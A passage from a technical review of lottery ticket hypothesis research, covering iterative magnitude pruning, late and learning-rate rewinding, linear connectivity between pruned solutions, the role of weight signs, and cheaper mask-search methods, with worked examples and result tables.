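Setting λ to −1 reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded similarity to earlier solutions. This let IMP find winning tickets again in training that was otherwise too unstable for it to work from step 0. These tickets were less accurate than subnetworks from late rewinding, perhaps because staying as close as possible to an old solution is too strict a requirement for a sparser network. The reversed penalty harmed reinitialized subnetworks.

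This is better causal evidence than a measurement of distance, because Maene and colleagues changed the similarity directly and accuracy changed with it. But the reinitialized control is weaker than it looks, because new random weights start almost at right angles to the earlier solutions, so the penalty starts near zero and can do little harm. An IMP subnetwork starts from the same weights as the earlier solutions did, and large-batch training takes few steps, so it is probably much more similar to them at the start. The penalty may therefore also push it away from its own starting values. The experiment shows that IMP needs to stay in roughly the same direction as before, but it can't fully separate the effect of returning to an old solution from the effect of keeping a good start.

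The attraction experiment is limited in a different way, because it gives the network information about the old weights throughout training, whereas IMP provides only the mask and the rewound weights. The experiment shows that guiding training back towards the old solutions is enough to recover part of the benefit, but it doesn't show that the mask alone provides this guidance.

Maene and colleagues also used the relearning idea to predict that IMP should work better without weight decay. If each round removes the smallest weights and the others return to similar values, the average size of the remaining weights should grow, and weight decay works against this growth. They observed the growth in stable runs. At a batch size of 512, which was on the border of stability, IMP without weight decay stayed accurate to higher sparsities, though it did slightly worse at low sparsity. This supports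 the idea, but weight decay also affects training in other ways.

Subnetworks do not always return exactly to earlier solutions. With a batch size of 2,048, solutions from successive rounds had no barrier between them at medium sparsity, but there were barriers at very low and very high sparsity. Maene and colleagues concluded that subnetworks return to similar regions, though not necessarily to the same linearly connected one.

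### Masks as subspaces

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul and colleagues explained geometrically how one round of IMP can lead to the next. A network with *D* weights is a point in *D*-dimensional space. A mask sets some coordinates to zero, which restricts the network to a subspace. With three weights, the mask (1, 1, 0) restricts the network to the plane where the third weight is zero. If the next round changes the mask to (1, 0, 0), the network is restricted to a line within that plane.

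The solution from the latest round lies in a region of networks that are about as accurate and have no barrier on the straight line to it. Paul and colleagues call this region a linearly connected sublevel set. Two networks on opposite sides of the region may still have a barrier between them.

If the new mask's subspace passes through this region, the subspace contains a sparser network about as accurate as the last one. Paul and colleagues propose that, at high sparsity, a round of IMP succeeds exactly when this happens. The mask then restricts the rewound network to a subspace that contains a good solution near the old one.

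They tested this on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 with ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each of 12 to 15 rounds. With a late enough rewind point, successive solutions were matching and had no barrier between them until the sparsity became too high, when both properties disappeared together. When the rewind point was step 0 or a later step that was still too early, successive solutions at high sparsity were neither matching nor connected.

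Paul and colleagues also mapped the error on a plane through three networks: the solution from one round, the same network just after pruning, and the solution after retraining. In early rounds, the pruned network stayed within the low-error region even before retraining. In later rounds, it left the region after pruning but returned with retraining. When IMP failed, the retrained network was outside the region too.

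The evidence is stronger for successful rounds than for failed ones, because a retrained network inside the region proves that the subspace passes through it. When the retrained network ends up outside the region, the subspace could still contain a good solution that SGD did not find. The subspace has thousands of dimensions, so a map of one plane would be unlikely to reveal that solution.

IMP can also stay linearly connected to the previous solution in every round without staying connected to the original one. On ImageNet, each matching subnetwork was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest. In the two-weight example from the section on instability analysis, the solutions (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) behave similarly, with a barrier of about 0.016 between neighbours but 0.32 between the first and the last.

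### How training finds its way back

The new subspace may contain a good solution, but SGD also has to reach it from the rewind point. Two successive rounds start from the same weights, except that the second sets the newly pruned ones to zero. If two newly pruned weights are 0.3 and 0.4 at the rewind point, removing them moves the starting point by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Training has to end in the same region despite this change.

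Paul and colleagues moved the starting point of each subnetwork in a random direction, by the same distance as the pruning step, and trained it again. At every sparsity where IMP found a matching subnetwork, training ended in the same linearly connected region after either the pruning or the random change. At these sparsities, a good rewind point must therefore tolerate a change as large as the pruning step, as well as being stable to SGD noise.

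This may explain why late rewinding is necessary even though the mask contains information from the end of training. At step 0, the mask may identify a subspace with a good solution, but a small change to the starting weights can send training elsewhere. A few hundred or thousand steps later, applying the same mask still changes the starting point, but training ends in the same region. A random mask fails from the same rewind point because tolerating the change doesn't help if the subspace has no good solution nearby.

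Paul and colleagues also took masks from IMP with learning-rate rewinding, applied them to the weights at the early rewind point, and reached the same error, so the mask does not have to come from weight rewinding.

The first pruning round is an exception. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a small barrier separated the full network from the first subnetwork, even with a good rewind point. The full networks did not tolerate random changes at this rewind point. Missing the original region did no harm because subnetworks at this low sparsity can match the full network's accuracy without being stable. But pruning produced a much smaller barrier than a random change of the same size, and Paul and colleagues could not explain why.

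### Why one round cannot remove too much

Paul and colleagues used a formula to estimate how many weights a single round can remove before the new subspace misses the low-error region. It depends on the shape of that region. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately

*L* = ½ Σᵢ λᵢ*x*ᵢ²,

where *x*ᵢ is the distance from the minimum in direction *i* and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the network can move a distance of *r*ᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in direction *i*. The region is therefore an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that is long in flat directions and short in steep ones.

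Whether a subspace passes through a region depends partly on their dimensions. In three-dimensional space, an endless line and an endless flat surface almost always meet because their dimensions add up to 3, but two lines usually miss each other because theirs add up to only 2. Similarly, in a space of *D* dimensions, a random *d*-dimensional subspace almost always meets an *s*-dimensional flat object if *d* + *s* is at least *D*.

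The low-error region has limited length in every direction, so its directions count only partly towards *s*. Suppose pruning moves the network a distance *R* from the minimum. From there, a direction with a radius much longer than *R* counts as almost a full dimension, and one with a much shorter radius counts for almost nothing. An earlier result by Larsen and colleagues, based on a theorem about random subspaces, gives each direction a value of *r*ᵢ²/(*R*² + *r*ᵢ²). Adding these values gives *s*, so the smallest number of dimensions that is likely to be enough is about

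*d*\* = *D* − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ²/(*R*² + *r*ᵢ²).

Here *D* is the number of weights before the current round. Removing a fraction *f* of them leaves *d* = (1 − *f*)*D* dimensions. Since *d* must be greater than *d*\*, the limit on pruning is

*f* < (1/*D*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ²/(*R*² + *r*ᵢ²).

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 weights, *R* = 5, and the region has a radius of 10 in 900 directions and 0.1 in the other 100. Each long direction contributes 100/(25 + 100) = 0.8, for a total of 720, while each short one contributes only 0.0004. The subspace therefore needs about 280 dimensions, and the round can remove about 72% of the weights. The table shows what happens when the long directions become shorter or pruning moves the network further.

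| Radius in the 900 long directions | Distance *R* | Dimensions needed, *d*\* | Most weights one round can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 280 | 72% |
| 10 | 10 | 550 | 45% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 820 | 18% |

Reducing the radius from 10 to 2.5 corresponds to a 16-fold increase in curvature. Removing 20% of the weights in one round would be safe in the first two cases but slightly too much in the third.

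One-shot pruning to high sparsity is difficult because it leaves a subspace with few dimensions and increases *R* by removing larger weights. Gradual pruning keeps both changes small in each round, and retraining then finds a new minimum from which the next round can start.

### Comparing the formula with real networks

To test the formula, Paul and colleagues estimated the curvature of trained networks in all directions and calculated the pruning limit for each round. They removed between 10% and 90% of the weights, in steps of ten percentage points, and retrained. For random pruning, the formula predicted fairly well which subnetworks would be matching. The limit fell in later rounds because the loss became steeper around the sparser solutions.

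Magnitude pruning sometimes worked slightly beyond the predicted limit. This extra advantage seems to come from the direction of the change, because the formula already accounts for the shorter *R* that comes from removing small weights. When Paul and colleagues mapped the error around trained networks, it rose more slowly when they removed the smallest 20% of weights than when they removed a random 20%. The formula treats the subspace as randomly oriented, so it cannot account for a pruning method that favours flat directions. Paul and colleagues do not know why small weights tend to lie in such directions.

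The agreement for random pruning is encouraging but approximate. The theory assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, and an experiment in steps of ten points can't locate the limit precisely. Paul and colleagues also used random pruning at one sparsity to work out how large a rise in training loss means the network no longer has matching accuracy, so the test is not completely independent of the data. The paper also defines *R* inconsistently. The main text uses the distance from the solution to its pruned version, while the appendix uses the distance from the solution to the retrained network, which can't be shorter because the pruned version is the nearest point in the new subspace.

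Another limitation is that the formula estimates only whether the subspace passes through the low-error region. IMP also needs SGD to reach that region from the rewind point.

The idea led to a more efficient pruning schedule. In each round, Paul and colleagues tried removing more than the usual 20% of the remaining weights and kept the largest amount that did not raise the training loss above a set limit. If even 20% exceeded the limit, they removed 20% anyway. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was pruned to 9% of its weights in 7 rounds instead of 11, which reduced compute by about a third without lowering accuracy. The savings on ImageNet were modest because the best amount to remove was close to 20% in the early rounds.

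### New small weights

After IMP removes the smallest weights, the ones that remain are all larger than those it removed. Suppose a network has ten weights with sizes 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. Removing the smallest two moves the network by √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. If the other eight keep their values, removing the next two moves it by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The distance *R* has more than doubled, so the formula allows less pruning. For another round to be as easy as the last, retraining has to make some of the remaining weights small again.

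Paul and colleagues found that after retraining with either weight rewinding or learning-rate rewinding, the distribution of weight sizes again contained many small values relative to the mean. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate changed the distribution much less. This left fewer small weights to prune, so the next pruning step moved the network further, and fine-tuning stopped producing matching subnetworks at a lower sparsity than rewinding did.

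This explanation is plausible, but Paul and colleagues also turned off weight decay during fine-tuning, which could partly explain why fine-tuning produced so few small weights. Fine-tuning with weight decay would show how much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

The result also seems to conflict with Maene and colleagues' histograms, in which stable IMP left few weights near zero. This may be partly a difference of scale, because Paul and colleagues divided the weights by their mean, so a weight can count as small even if the weights have grown overall. The training recipes also differed, with Maene and colleagues using large batches and resetting to step 0, while Paul and colleagues rewound to a later step.

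Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for why fine-tuning performs poorly in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. They suggest that small steps keep the network near the minimum that pruning has just damaged, while rewinding lets it find a better one. In the last pruning round of ResNet-20, fine-tuning ended at a point with higher curvature than weight rewinding did. By Paul and colleagues' formula, high curvature would make further pruning harder, so both explanations could be right. But Saleem and colleagues fine-tuned for only 40 epochs, compared with 160 for full training, so the amount of training may also have mattered.

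### Are successive solutions connected?

Saleem and colleagues disagree with Paul and colleagues about whether solutions from successive rounds are linearly connected. They pruned ResNet-20 in ten rounds, rewinding to step 2,000 each time, and measured the training loss at 501 points between each pair of successive solutions. They found a barrier in every round. They also found barriers for VGG-16, which they pruned by 40% per round.

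The two results can both be correct because Paul and colleagues measured test error, which can stay the same while the loss rises. Suppose one network gives an image's correct class a probability of 99%, and an intermediate network gives it 60%. Both classify the image correctly, so the error doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Saleem and colleagues suggest that the networks between successive solutions generalize about equally well. Paul and colleagues also counted two networks as connected if the rise in error was within the normal variation between training runs, whereas a plot of the loss can show much smaller barriers.

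Saleem and colleagues argue that the loss is the better measure because SGD follows the loss, not the test error. This is reasonable for questions about how the weights move during training. They also argue that barriers must exist, since otherwise SGD would have gone directly to the sparser solution in the previous round, but this does not follow. The gradient does not push SGD along a flat line between two solutions, and SGD does not favor weights that are exactly zero.

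Their other results fit the idea that IMP stays near its earlier solutions. They mapped the training loss around the networks and found all the IMP solutions in one connected low-loss region, while a randomly reinitialized subnetwork ended outside it. Such a region can contain small barriers as long as they stay below the chosen loss limit. The map is only suggestive because it projects a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions onto a plane, where distant points can appear close together.

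Retraining also found new weights rather than restoring the old ones. In eight of the ten rounds, the new solution was farther from the rewind point than the previous solution was after pruning. The loss at the new solution was lower and rose less steeply. Retraining can be called "relearning" in the sense that it returns to the same region and to similar predictions, but it does not recover the same network.

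Adnan and colleagues question the barriers that Paul and colleagues found between the full network and sparse ones. Averaging two networks can produce a network with weaker internal signals, an effect called variance collapse. If a hidden unit's signals in the two networks are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of only 0.5. This weakening can build up over many layers, so the averaged network may perform badly even if its weights are otherwise suitable. REPAIR corrects this by rescaling the hidden units.

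With this correction, Adnan and colleagues found only a small error barrier between a full network and its sparse versions, even with only 10% of the weights remaining. They concluded that these networks all lie in the same linearly connected region, and that Paul and colleagues had reached a different conclusion because they did not correct for variance collapse.

The correction changes the networks being compared, since a rescaled network is no longer exactly on the straight line between the other two. The corrected comparison may still be the more relevant test for networks with batch normalization, because the mismatch with stored statistics that affects averaged networks never arises during SGD.

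Adnan and colleagues also made their masks differently, using IMP with fine-tuning, whereas Paul and colleagues rewound the weights. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is likely to keep the mask closer to the full network's solution, which could make a connection easier to find. One of Adnan and colleagues' error maps used a ResNet-20 four times the usual width on CIFAR-10, while Paul and colleagues found the barriers next to the full network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Applying the correction to the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks would show how much of each barrier comes from variance collapse.

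## Attempts to find trainable subnetworks without late rewinding

Late rewinding starts a sparse network from weights that already contain some information about the task, and training from them is stable enough to return to a good solution. If these two properties are why late rewinding works, other methods that provide them should work too. Maene and colleagues had partial success using large batches. Other researchers have kept the trained weights, kept only their signs, or chosen the mask differently.

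### Restarting the learning rate instead of the weights

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compared the three common ways to retrain a pruned network. The table shows how each would retrain ResNet-50 for 60 epochs, when the network normally trains for 90. The last row is a control that combines early weights with a low learning rate.

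| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Epoch 90 | 0.0004 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Epoch 30 | 0.04, then 0.004, then 0.0004 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Epoch 90 | 0.04, then 0.004, then 0.0004 |
| Low-rate weight rewinding | Epoch 30 | 0.0004 throughout |

The experiments tested these methods on image classifiers and on GNMT, a translation network with 165 million weights, using ten retraining times for each. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning, and learning-rate rewinding did as well as weight rewinding or slightly better. The control, which returned to early weights without the higher learning rate, did worse than fine-tuning. Returning to early weights therefore has no benefit by itself, and the higher learning rate seems to matter more.

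ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with 16.8% of its weights when it was pruned over repeated rounds with learning-rate rewinding. Weight rewinding nearly matched learning-rate rewinding in every case except GNMT at high sparsity.

Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding differed most when retraining lasted as long as the original training. At that length, weight rewinding resets the weights to step 0, and accuracy dropped, as it had in 2019. Learning-rate rewinding usually did best with the longest retraining. Both methods reliably beat fine-tuning when retraining took between 25% and 90% of the original training time, which for weight rewinding means rewinding to a point between 10% and 75% of the way through training. When Renda and colleagues removed whole convolutional filters instead of individual weights, resetting to step 0 did not reduce accuracy.

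Late rewinding is therefore unnecessary if the goal is only an accurate sparse network. Restarting the learning rate also makes some of the remaining weights small again, which prepares the network for the next round of pruning. But the comparison slightly favors learning-rate rewinding, because its weights keep training between rounds. Reaching 16.8% of the weights takes eight rounds after the initial training, so the remaining weights of ResNet-50 train for up to 810 epochs in total, compared with 90 for rewound weights. The advantage may not extend to every network, since *Reproducibility Study* (2021) repeated the comparison and found that learning-rate rewinding can lower accuracy on large Wide ResNets.

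Learning-rate rewinding also does not show whether a sparse network can train from an early state, because each round starts from fully trained weights. Researchers studied which properties of the trained weights a subnetwork needs to find out what an early state lacks.

### Weights that have to cross zero

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024) argued in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* that resetting the weights can discard signs that the full network has learned and that a sparse network can't easily relearn. They proved this for a network with one hidden unit, whose output is *a* · max(*wx*, 0). The network has to return positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, so *a* = *w* = 1 is a solution.

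If *a* starts at 0.5 and *w* at −0.5, the unit outputs zero for positive inputs and receives no updates from them. For an input of −1, it outputs 0.25 instead of the correct value of zero, so training moves both weights toward zero. The updates shrink as *w* approaches zero, so *w* never becomes positive, and the network ends up outputting zero for every input.

An extra input can make *w* cross zero, even if that input is irrelevant to the task. For example, the output could be *a* · max(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, 0), with the correct answer still depending only on *x*₁ and training starting from *a* = 0.7, *w*₁ = −0.5 and *w*₂ = 0.5.

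- For the input (1, 2), the sum inside the brackets is 0.5, so the unit is active. It outputs 0.35 instead of 1.
- For the input (−1, 2), the sum is 1.5, and the unit outputs 1.05 instead of 0.

With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, these two examples together raise *w*₁ by about 0.12 and lower *w*₂ by about 0.06. With enough varied inputs, training ends near *a* = *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. Magnitude pruning then correctly removes *w*₂. The outcome after pruning depends on how *w*₁ is reset.

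| Method | Value of *w*₁ after pruning | Can the network learn the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to step 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Reset to a step after *w*₁ crosses zero | Positive | Yes |
| Keep the trained weights | About 1 | Yes |
| Reset the magnitude but keep the trained sign | 0.5 | Yes |

The pruned network can learn only if *a* and *w*₁ both start positive, so with random signs, resetting to step 0 fails for three of the four sign combinations. Learning-rate rewinding fails for only two, because training the larger network can correct the sign of *w*₁ but not the sign of *a*. Gadhikar and Burkholz confirmed this in simulations where they pruned ten inputs down to one.

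SGD noise does not cause this failure. Two runs that start from *w* = −0.5 both end with weights near zero and no barrier between them. The starting state is stable, but the network can't learn from it. Late rewinding can therefore help for a reason that has little to do with noise, because it lets the full network correct some signs before pruning removes the connections needed to correct them.

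Real networks have many units and therefore more ways to avoid such a failure, so Gadhikar and Burkholz also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They compared learning-rate rewinding with weight rewinding to a point after warmup. Learning-rate rewinding was more accurate on all three datasets. With learning-rate rewinding, the weights' signs changed mostly in the early pruning rounds and then settled, whereas with weight rewinding many of the same signs had to change again in every round and often flipped back and forth.

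Learning-rate rewinding outperformed weight rewinding partly because it found better masks, which usually improved weight rewinding too. But it also trained better than weight rewinding with the same mask, even a random one, once the normalization parameters were reset after each round.

The most direct test combined the mask and signs from learning-rate rewinding with magnitudes reset in every round to their values after warmup. This matched the accuracy of learning-rate rewinding on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the trained magnitudes were not needed. However, resetting the magnitudes to their values after warmup is still late rewinding.

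Correct signs also matter more on harder tasks. When Gadhikar and Burkholz randomly flipped 30% of the signs in each layer at 20% sparsity, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both recovered fully on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, flipping 80% of the signs at 83% sparsity initially hurt learning-rate rewinding more than weight rewinding, perhaps because the network no longer had enough spare weights to correct the signs.

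### Random magnitudes with trained signs

*Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) pruned several networks on CIFAR-100 to about 9% of their weights with learning-rate rewinding, then kept only the mask and the signs and replaced the magnitudes with random ones. The result was no better than using the mask without the signs. Training was also unstable and ended at a solution separated from the original pruned one by a high barrier.

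The problem was in the normalization layers. After rescaling a signal, these layers multiply it by a learned scale, which starts at 1, and add a learned shift, which starts at 0. The scale is almost always positive, so its sign carries almost no information, and resetting the shift to zero erases its sign. When Oh and colleagues kept the trained normalization parameters and randomized only the magnitudes of the other parameters, training became stable and reached a solution with similar accuracy to the original and a low barrier to it. This may explain why Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found in 2020 that trained signs helped little without their magnitudes.

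To remove the dependence on trained normalization parameters, Oh and colleagues changed learning-rate rewinding into a method they call AWS, for "A Winning Sign". Each time the network processes a batch, AWS draws a random number α between 0 and 1 and uses the normalization parameters

α*ψ* + (1 − α)*ψ*₀,

where *ψ* are the current values and *ψ*₀ the initial ones. If a scale has fallen from 1 to 0.4 and α is 0.5, the network uses 0.7 for that batch. The other weights therefore have to work across the whole line between the trained and initial normalization parameters. After pruning, Oh and colleagues applied the mask and signs to new random magnitudes, reset the normalization parameters, and trained as usual.

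The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. MobileNetV2 is a compact convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention. "LRR" stands for learning-rate rewinding.

| Network | Weights remaining | Full network | LRR | Random magnitudes, LRR signs | AWS | Random magnitudes, AWS signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.26 | 75.11 | 73.20 | 74.48 | 74.65 |
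| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.26 | 74.58 | 71.94 | 73.63 | 73.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 41% | 69.42 | 69.25 | 67.99 | 68.75 | 68.66 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.42 | 67.76 | 64.03 | 66.17 | 66.02 |
| MLP-Mixer | 21% | 59.57 | 59.18 | 57.54 | 59.23 | 59.17 |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.57 | 58.61 | 56.91 | 58.77 | 58.62 |

Randomizing the magnitudes lowers LRR's accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points but changes AWS's by less than 0.2 points in every row, so the transfer works very well with AWS. Matching the full network is harder, partly because AWS itself is less accurate than LRR on the two convolutional networks. ResNet-50 with AWS signs is 0.6 points less accurate than the full network when it keeps 27% of its weights, and 1.6 points less accurate when it keeps 14%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the subnetworks were also stable and had fairly low barriers to the AWS solution. AWS is not always necessary, since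 ordinary LRR signs were enough for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100.

Signs help because a mask alone allows many starting regions. In the earlier example where the mask (1, 1, 0) leaves a plane, the signs (+, −, 0) restrict the starting point to one quarter of it, and the sign of each additional weight halves the region again. ResNet-50 pruned to 14% of its weights has about 3.6 million signs to set. In the example with one hidden unit, the mask correctly keeps *w*₁, but training can succeed only if *w*₁ also starts with the right sign.

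These subnetworks show that a sparse network can start from random magnitudes without returning to an early checkpoint. They are not winning tickets as defined in this report, because about half of the random weights must first change sign, and the correct signs come from a trained network. On ImageNet, finding them took 20 epochs of initial training and another 5 per pruning round.

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) also concluded that correct signs are sufficient for training a sparse network from scratch, but that methods that prune before training do not find them. They rewrote the weights in a form that provably allows more sign changes during sparse training. This improved accuracy but did not close the gap to methods that start with a full network.

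### Stable masks from synthetic images

Another way to avoid late rewinding is to look for a mask that makes training stable from step 0. In *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, Luke McDermott and Rahul Parhi did this with distilled data, a small set of synthetic images optimized so that training on them has much the same effect as training on the full dataset. Their distilled versions of CIFAR-10 had between 1 and 50 images per class, compared with 5,000 in the original training set.

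In one experiment, IMP was run from step 0 with distilled images, and the final subnetwork was then trained on real ones. Two training runs of the same subnetwork had no barrier between them, both on CIFAR-10 with ConvNet-3, a three-layer convolutional network, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet-10. The full networks and the ordinary IMP subnetworks were unstable from the same starting weights. IMP with distilled images and ordinary IMP produced almost unrelated masks. These results show that an unstable full network can contain a stable subnetwork at step 0.

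The stable subnetworks nevertheless ended with higher training loss than the unstable IMP subnetworks. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that stability guarantees full accuracy. Earlier exceptions included subnetworks rewound so late that they had little training left, but these stable subnetworks trained for the full schedule. The result is consistent with the 2020 finding that very sparse subnetworks must be stable to match the full network, because the unstable subnetworks did better than the stable ones but did not necessarily match the full network.

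A plausible reason is that the distilled images leave out unusual details of the real ones. McDermott and Parhi suggest that IMP keeps weights that learn these details, which makes the loss surface sharper but lets the network fit the data better. To test this, they measured the curvature of the loss for each weight of ConvNet-3 and found a standard deviation of 0.035 for the full network. With 60% of the weights removed, it was 0.056 for IMP and 0.029 for distilled data. With 90% removed, it was 0.059 for IMP and 0.035 for distilled data, so the distilled subnetwork was flatter than the IMP one but no flatter than the full network. Curvature alone therefore does not explain why this subnetwork is stable when the full network isn't.

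On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the distilled masks were as accurate as IMP masks reset to step 0 and took 150 times fewer training examples to find. But neither method matched the full network's accuracy beyond about 40% sparsity. On CIFAR-100, where the distilled images are a poorer substitute for the real ones, the distilled masks were less accurate than the IMP masks.

McDermott and Parhi then combined the two methods. They pruned with distilled images for eight rounds, which left a stable subnetwork with 16.8% of the weights, then continued with ordinary IMP on real images, still resetting to step 0. On a subset of ImageNet, the combination found winning tickets beyond 90% sparsity, where ordinary IMP found none. At high sparsity, its subnetworks were about as accurate as those from IMP with late rewinding to epoch 3. The eight distilled rounds added almost no compute.

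The combined method is the strongest evidence so far that late rewinding is only one way to make sparse training work, because it starts from the original random weights and keeps all the information from training in the mask. It also supports the view that only the subnetwork has to be stable. But the result comes from small networks and datasets, and stability was best when the distilled images had been optimized for the same architecture. Distilled versions of the full ImageNet are still much less useful for training than the real images, so the method can't yet replace late rewinding for ResNet-50.

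### Searching for a mask without repeated training

IMP chooses its mask by training the network many times. Methods that need less computation score each weight before or early in training, but a score for one weight can't account for what happens when others are removed too. For example, if two hidden units do the same job, each looks unnecessary on its own, but removing both damages the network. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (December 2025), Tanay Arora and Christof Teuscher used Concrete Ticket Search to search for the whole set of kept weights at once.

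1. Train the full network to step *k* and freeze its weights.
2. Assign each weight a probability *p* of staying in the network.
3. For each batch, multiply every weight by a soft mask value *s* between 0 and 1, and adjust the probabilities so that the masked network's outputs resemble the full network's. A second term keeps the expected number of weights near the target.
4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train the subnetwork from step *k*.

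The soft mask makes the search possible with gradient descent, which can't directly adjust a list of zeros and ones. Its values are

*s* = σ((ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ε)/τ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), ε is random noise and τ is 2/3. Without the noise, a probability of 0.9 gives a mask value of 0.96, and a probability of 0.1 gives 0.04, so most values stay close to 0 or 1.

The most effective measure of resemblance was the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q* ln(*q*/*r*), where *q* and *r* are the probabilities that the sparse and full networks assign to each class. It is zero if the outputs are identical. If the full network assigns 90% and 10% to two classes and the sparse one assigns 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

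The table compares the method with IMP and late rewinding. "Top-3" and "top-5" count an image as correct if the right class is among the network's three or five best guesses. The times include the search and the final training.

| Network | Weights remaining | Accuracy measure | Concrete Ticket Search | IMP with late rewinding | Time, search | Time, IMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | Top-1 | 81.7% | 83.5% | 7.9 min | 78.7 min |
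| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | Top-1 | 74.0% | 68.3% | 7.9 min | 95.2 min |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | Top-1 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 7.9 min | 108.3 min |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | Top-1 | 66.3% | 71.3% | 20.7 h | 35.2 h |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1% | Top-3 | 65.4% | 60.5% | 20.8 h | 59.1 h |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1% | Top-5 | 24.2% | 6.7% | 20.7 h | 82.6 h |

The savings are large, and the search outperforms IMP at extreme sparsity. But none of these subnetworks comes close to the accuracy of the full networks, which reach 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on ImageNet. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that IMP remains better at the sparsities where it can match the full network. To save compute on ImageNet, they had IMP remove 54% of the remaining weights per round instead of 20%, which probably made it less accurate.

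The search replaces IMP's repeated training runs but keeps late rewinding. It starts from step 3,000 for ResNet-20, step 6,000 for VGG-16 and epoch 18 for ResNet-50. These points are much later than those at which the subnetworks in Frankle and colleagues' 2020 study became stable, although the new subnetworks are also far sparser. Arora and Teuscher also ran the search at step 0. The resulting subnetworks did better than versions with shuffled masks or new random weights, so the search had found something specific to the starting weights, but this does not show that the subnetworks are matching.

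The results also give little support to the idea that a good mask must preserve how the full network trains. The divergence compares outputs at a single step, before the subnetwork trains. Another version of the search tried to match the two networks' gradients, which is closer to matching how they train, but its subnetworks were much less accurate. Arora and Teuscher attribute this to noise in the gradient measure. On ResNet-20, IMP subnetworks scored worse than those from every method except random pruning on nearly all the measures tested, even at sparsities where IMP was the most accurate. A subnetwork can therefore train well from the rewind point without behaving like the full network there.

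### Results from 2026

Later experiments confirm that small networks can do without late rewinding. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 84.74% accuracy with 30% of its weights kept and reset to their values at step 0, compared with 84.87% for the full network. With 10% of the weights, it reached 83.72%, more than a point below the full network but above the 80.92% it reached from new random weights.

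*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applied the same kind of control to Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. On CIFAR-10, IMP subnetworks of a ResNet, a VGG and a small vision transformer did better than versions with new random weights or shuffled masks, and the gap was largest for the transformer.

Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, avoided rewinding by gradually removing the smallest weights during a single training run. They raised the sparsity of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 steadily from 0% to 72.9% over 200 epochs, and it reached 95.12% accuracy. They compare this with 90.5% for lottery tickets, a figure taken from earlier work. That figure probably comes from Frankle and Carbin's much smaller "ResNet-18", which could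 not reach 95% even without pruning. If so, the comparison is misleading. Their own full network is a fairer baseline, and the pruned versions matched its accuracy to within 0.1 points at sparsities from 70% to 85%. Like learning-rate rewinding, this method produces an accurate sparse network without an early rewind point, but the weights learn while the network still has many more connections than the final mask keeps.

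## Whether a mask found in one run fits another

Finding a mask with IMP takes many rounds of training, so reusing one across runs would save a lot of compute. Two runs can share their starting weights and differ only in SGD noise, share their starting weights but use different pruning methods, or start from different random weights. In each case, whether the masks keep the same weights is a separate question from whether one run's mask works in the other. Two masks with few positions in common can work equally well on the same weights, and a mask that fails in another network may work there after its entries are reordered.

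### The overlap expected by chance

The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. If two unrelated masks each keep a share *p* of the weights, both keep a given weight with probability *p*², and at least one keeps it with probability 2*p* − *p*². The expected overlap is therefore about

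*p*²/(2*p* − *p*²) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Weights remaining | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 16.8% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The overlap between unrelated masks falls from 67% after one round of IMP to 9% after eight, so a falling overlap does not show that two runs are diverging.

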